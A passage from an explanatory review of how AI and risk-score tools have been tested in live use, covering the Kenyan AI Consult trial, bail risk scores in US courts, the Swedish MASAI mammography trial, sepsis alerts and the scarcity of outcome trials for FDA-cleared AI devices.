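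Other methods check whether the model's performance has changed, without estimating by how much. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed one that can detect worsening calibration even when doctors intervene, under certain assumptions about who receives treatment. They also examined how too much trust in a model can delay detection.

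Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial to learn whether a tool helps patients. Researchers would randomly choose which doctors or other caregivers can see the predictions, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers cannot see the predictions.

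## Trials and field studies of tools in use

In 2025, researchers ran a cluster-randomised trial at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who qualify with a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. To check their work, Penda built AI Consult, which uses the language model GPT-4o. Each time a clinical officer fills in part of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the drugs, the model reviews everything entered so far and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before continuing but can then ignore it. An earlier version gave advice only when someone clicked a button, and staff used it in about 60% of visits.

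### The Kenyan studies

Before the trial, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent physicians who read the records afterwards found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

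The physicians could judge only what a clinician had written down. The largest improvement was a 32% reduction in history-taking errors. If a clinical officer asks about a cough but doesn't record the answer, a physician reading the notes will probably count it as an omission. A tool that warns about missing details can therefore improve the ratings without changing how anyone treats the patient.

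Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to AI Consult. They randomised officers rather than patients because what an officer learned from the tool with one patient would carry over to the next. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, and interviewers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit.

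Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two doctors from an expert panel judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in. They knew how the case had turned out, so hindsight may have made them harsher, but it should have affected both groups equally.

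The table gives odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that the result was more common, or the rating better, with the tool.

| Result | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the record | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the record | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
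| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

The first two rows come from experts' ratings of 2,000 visits and agree with the earlier study. The last row seems to conflict with the raw percentages. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests that the tool helped, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, which makes the tool look slightly harmful.

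The likeliest reason is that the two groups attended different clinics. Because the researchers randomised officers, each clinic's patients did not split evenly. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another, Pipeline, supplied 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics where most patients saw an officer with the tool, the raw comparison blames the tool for the difference between clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

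| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 failures in 400 (0.75%) | 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 failures in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients treated with it attended the clinic where failures were more common. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, which removes most of this distortion. Their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, which makes this agreement weaker evidence for the tool.

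The adjusted result is still compatible with no effect, since the interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one would fit the data well.

The result was imprecise mainly because the trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, a very large effect for advice that clinicians can ignore. Agweyu and colleagues partly blame failures being rarer than expected, but the control group's failure rate was 2%, as they had planned. With the same allowance for clustering, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 23% reduction.

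Several features of the trial may explain why better records did not clearly lead to better outcomes. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the experts may partly have rated the model's writing. The experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so better advice could have helped few people within two weeks. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool might do more in clinics with weaker care.

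### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

The bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in the second section, also randomised the advice. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge the defendant's Public Safety Assessment only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group.

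This design avoids part of the selective labels problem. A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits an offence, or by setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The file shows only the first kind of mistake. The counts below come from the draft by Imai and colleagues and cover the first year's cases. "Released" means that the judge required a signature but no money.

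| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released, no new offence | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Released, new offence | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Scores were assigned to cases at random, so the share of defendants who would commit no offence if released should be about the same in both columns. These defendants either went free, and appear in the first row of percentages, or received unnecessary bail. If the share who went free is 0.7 points larger with the score, the share who received unnecessary bail must be 0.7 points smaller. Nobody knows how many defendants received unnecessary bail in either column, but the random assignment makes it possible to calculate the difference between the columns. The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That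 would be false if, for example, hearing the judge mention the score deterred a defendant from offending.

Releases followed by a new offence also fell, by 1.1 points, so the judge made just under 2 points fewer total mistakes with the score. That difference could easily be due to chance, since a standard 95% interval for these counts runs from 9 points fewer mistakes to more than 5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a slightly updated version of the data, found no statistically significant improvement overall or for any group of defendants they examined.

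The judge's decisions matched the score's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it. But the changes did not clearly fall on the cases where the judge would otherwise have been wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for when to show the recommendation. Their rule would show it only for defendants with a warning flag for violence and fairly high scores on the other two scales, and would lower the share of mistakes by only about one percentage point.

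The Wisconsin trial doesn't refute simulations showing much larger gains from bail algorithms in New York. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points system, while the New York model drew on far more data. The interim Wisconsin results also come from a single county.

### How judges in Kentucky and Virginia responded

Kentucky adopted risk scores without a field trial, but researchers could still follow judges' responses over several years. In 2011, the state began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people before trial. These changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and offences before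 trial also rose somewhat.

Judges in Kentucky could override the default, and Alex Albright reported in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that they were more likely to do so for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Replaying the score on past cases would have missed this disparity, because it came from how judges used the score.

Virginia gave judges a risk score for sentencing, hoping they would send fewer low-risk people to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rates as high-risk because young people reoffend more often. Many judges consider youth a reason for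 leniency, so this may have been deliberate rather than a failure to understand the score.

These studies provide weaker evidence than a randomised trial would, because other things were changing in both states at the same time. But they cover whole court systems for years, long enough to show the fading response in Kentucky, which would be hard to detect in a short experiment.

### Breast screening in Sweden

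Promising retrospective results held up much better in mammography. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Retrospective tests suggested that software could sort the images by risk, so that most would need only one reader. The software in the Swedish trial, Transpara, scores each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that retrospective tests of the same version had placed 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening in the top tenth. The top tenth also contained 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next appointment.

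The MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with AI risk scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software marked suspicious areas in the riskiest 30% of examinations. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
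| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), and the others come from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026). Radiologists also did about 44% fewer readings. That saving was easy to predict from old images. If nine-tenths of examinations need one reader and a tenth need two, the average falls from 2 readings per examination to 1.1, a reduction of 45%.

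The trial mainly tested whether a single reader would miss more cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the method narrowly passed. Lund University, where the trial's leaders work, announced that there were fewer interval cancers. That is true of the women in the trial, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.41).

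The trial's confidence interval rules out a reduction in interval cancers of nearly half, although the tenth of women with the highest AI scores had 45% of these cancers in the retrospective study. The retrospective figure shouldn't be read as the share AI would prevent. Among 1,000 women, 100 are in the top tenth, and they would have about 0.8 of the 1.76 interval cancers. Fewer than one in 100 women in this group would therefore go on to have an interval cancer. Radiologists can't recall all of them for further tests, and still have to see something suspicious in the image before recalling anyone.

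Some earlier research couldn't have revealed this difficulty. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* used an older version of the software on mammograms from 461 women who all later had an interval cancer. Such a sample can show how many missed cancers the software would flag, but not how many healthy women it would also flag.

The rise in the share of cancers found at screening came mostly from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers may have been found at a later screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises this share just as much as finding a dangerous one. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but the researchers present these counts only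 as descriptions and have not shown an effect on deaths.

The evidence is therefore strongest for the claim that AI saves radiologists' time without making screening worse. Jessie Gommers, lead author on the final results, said in AJMC (2026) that they potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

Routine screening elsewhere has produced similar results. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings when Denmark introduced AI, while false positives fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither study randomised the women, so differences between the groups could explain part of these gains, but the similar results in MASAI make this less of a concern.

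Mammography avoids several problems that affect replays in other fields. The software receives the same image in a replay as in live use, and that image doesn't reflect any doctor's suspicion. A biopsy usually settles whether a woman has cancer. In the trial, a computer assigned each woman to a group after her images were complete.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Studies of live sepsis alerts have reported large benefits, but their designs are weaker. One of the best-known studies evaluated TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, at five American hospitals. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (2022), Adams, Henry and colleagues examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a doctor or nurse confirmed within three hours than among the rest,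 after adjusting for how sick the patients were.

The system alerted staff about every patient in this comparison, so the study compares quick responses with slow or missing ones and has no group without the tool. Staff may respond slowly because the ward is overloaded or because the patient has several confusing illnesses, and either could raise the risk of death by itself. The result fits the idea that acting on a correct alert helps, but it can't show how many of the patients treated quickly would have been treated just as quickly without an alert.

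*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) examined Epic's sepsis model, whose first version performed no better than chance in the audit that counted only scores produced before doctors acted. The study compared 86,884 hospital stays from before clinicians could see the model's output with 14,254 from the four months afterwards. The researchers used the earlier stays to predict what would have happened in the later period without the model.

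| | Expected without the model | Observed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Prolonged stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Received antibiotics | 47.04% | 43.52% |

A one-third fall in deaths among all hospital patients is hard to credit to a sepsis alert, because most patients never develop sepsis. The model would have had to prevent nearly 90 deaths in four months. Antibiotic use and sepsis cases also fell. This might mean that doctors treated patients more precisely, but both would also fall if the later patients were healthier to begin with.

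There are signs that the patients changed. The study includes about 6,000 stays a month before the switch and about 3,400 a month after it. The later period ended on 26 December, before most of the winter, whereas the earlier one included a whole winter. The researchers' predictions can correct for differences that appear in the records, but not for others. To rule out such explanations, a hospital could turn on the alerts ward by ward in random order and compare wards with and without them in the same month.

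### How rare such evidence is

Few tools have been tested in this way. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025.

| | Devices |
|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 |
| With results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 |
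| Tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life | 3 |

Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, and this doesn't require a new clinical trial. The existing device may never have had one either. Insurers may pay for the new device whether or not anyone has shown that it helps patients, so a company gains little by funding a trial.

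The count of three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the regulator's summaries, which would miss trials that other researchers began after a device was on sale. They also did not count trials of ordinary medical devices, so it is unclear how much worse the record is for AI. Even if they missed nine out of ten trials, about 98% of the devices would still have no evidence on patient outcomes.

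Most published trials have favourable results. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials from 2018 to 2023, of which 70 (81%) met their main goal. That figure is a poor guide to how often AI helps patients, because more than half of the trials measured diagnostic performance, such as how many polyps a doctor found during a colonoscopy. In a separate review of 21 colonoscopy trials, AI helped doctors find more polyps but did not significantly increase detection of the advanced growths that matter most.

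Whether a trial is a success in such a count can depend on which main outcome the researchers chose. The Kenyan trial failed to show a benefit on its main outcome, but it would have been a success if the researchers had chosen the experts' ratings of diagnoses instead.

The 86 trials were also small and similar. The median trial had 359 patients, 63% took place at a single centre, and four groups ran 24 of the 37 trials in gastroenterology. Han and colleagues suspect that many unfavourable results are never published. They cite a search that found 627 registered trials of AI technology but readily identifiable publications for only nine. Some of the others were still running, so these figures can't be used to count the results that researchers have withheld.

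### Objections to trials

Developers have reasonable objections to running trials, starting with cost. To run a trial across several hospitals, researchers have to connect to different record systems, train staff and agree on how to define each outcome. But a trial costs much less if the organisation builds it into its normal work. The Wisconsin court needed only the last digit of the case number to assign cases to groups. In Sweden, the system that stores mammograms assigned women to groups automatically, and each radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read in a session. In Kenya, the researchers enrolled all their patients in 12 weeks, and the language model cost about four cents per patient. Following up patients by phone and paying experts to judge their cases would have cost far more.

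Rare outcomes are harder to study. In the Kenyan trial, 31 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis died or went to hospital, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group. The researchers considered extending the trial to study these events but decided against it after simulations suggested that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

A trial can be smaller if it measures a more common outcome, but that outcome may improve without a clear benefit to patients. In the Kenyan results, ratings of the records clearly improved, but the effect on patients remained uncertain. A better compromise is to choose a common event that patients would care about, such as a return visit for persistent symptoms, and to report the range of effects consistent with the data. MASAI instead tested whether the AI method was acceptably safe while saving work. Such a trial doesn't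 need to prove that the tool prevents disease, provided that the saving is worthwhile.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence: retrospective tests on varied data before authorisation, a live study of at least 500 patients around the time of authorisation, and a trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards that measures outcomes that matter to patients. The order is sensible, but 2,000 patients will often be too few. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, a trial of that size could reliably detect an improvement only if the failure rate fell to about 0.6% or lower. Regulators would do better to base the trial's size on how common the outcome is.

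A growing objection to trials is that the model will be obsolete before the results are published. Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in the spring of 2025 and published in 2026, when OpenAI had already released much stronger models. They describe their results as "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". A newer model might give better advice, so a null result for GPT-4o is weak evidence against the newer model.

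But some of what such a trial measures does not depend on the model. Officers in Kenya took only some of the advice even when experts considered it sound, and a more accurate model won't necessarily change that. Penda built AI Consult so that it could swap in another model without redesigning the rest. A clinic that keeps the same warnings and routines could use old cases to check that a new model's advice is at least as good, then randomise again for a few months to see whether staff and patients respond differently. It could also keep randomising and replace the model in the AI group whenever a better one appears. This would test the service patients receive rather than one version of its software.

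Some questions don't need a randomised trial. Han and colleagues point out that researchers can compare a radiologist's accuracy with and without AI by having the same images read both ways, which removes any difference between patients. This works because reading an image doesn't change it. Once a doctor has removed a polyp or given a patient antibiotics, the case has changed and researchers can't repeat it under the other condition.
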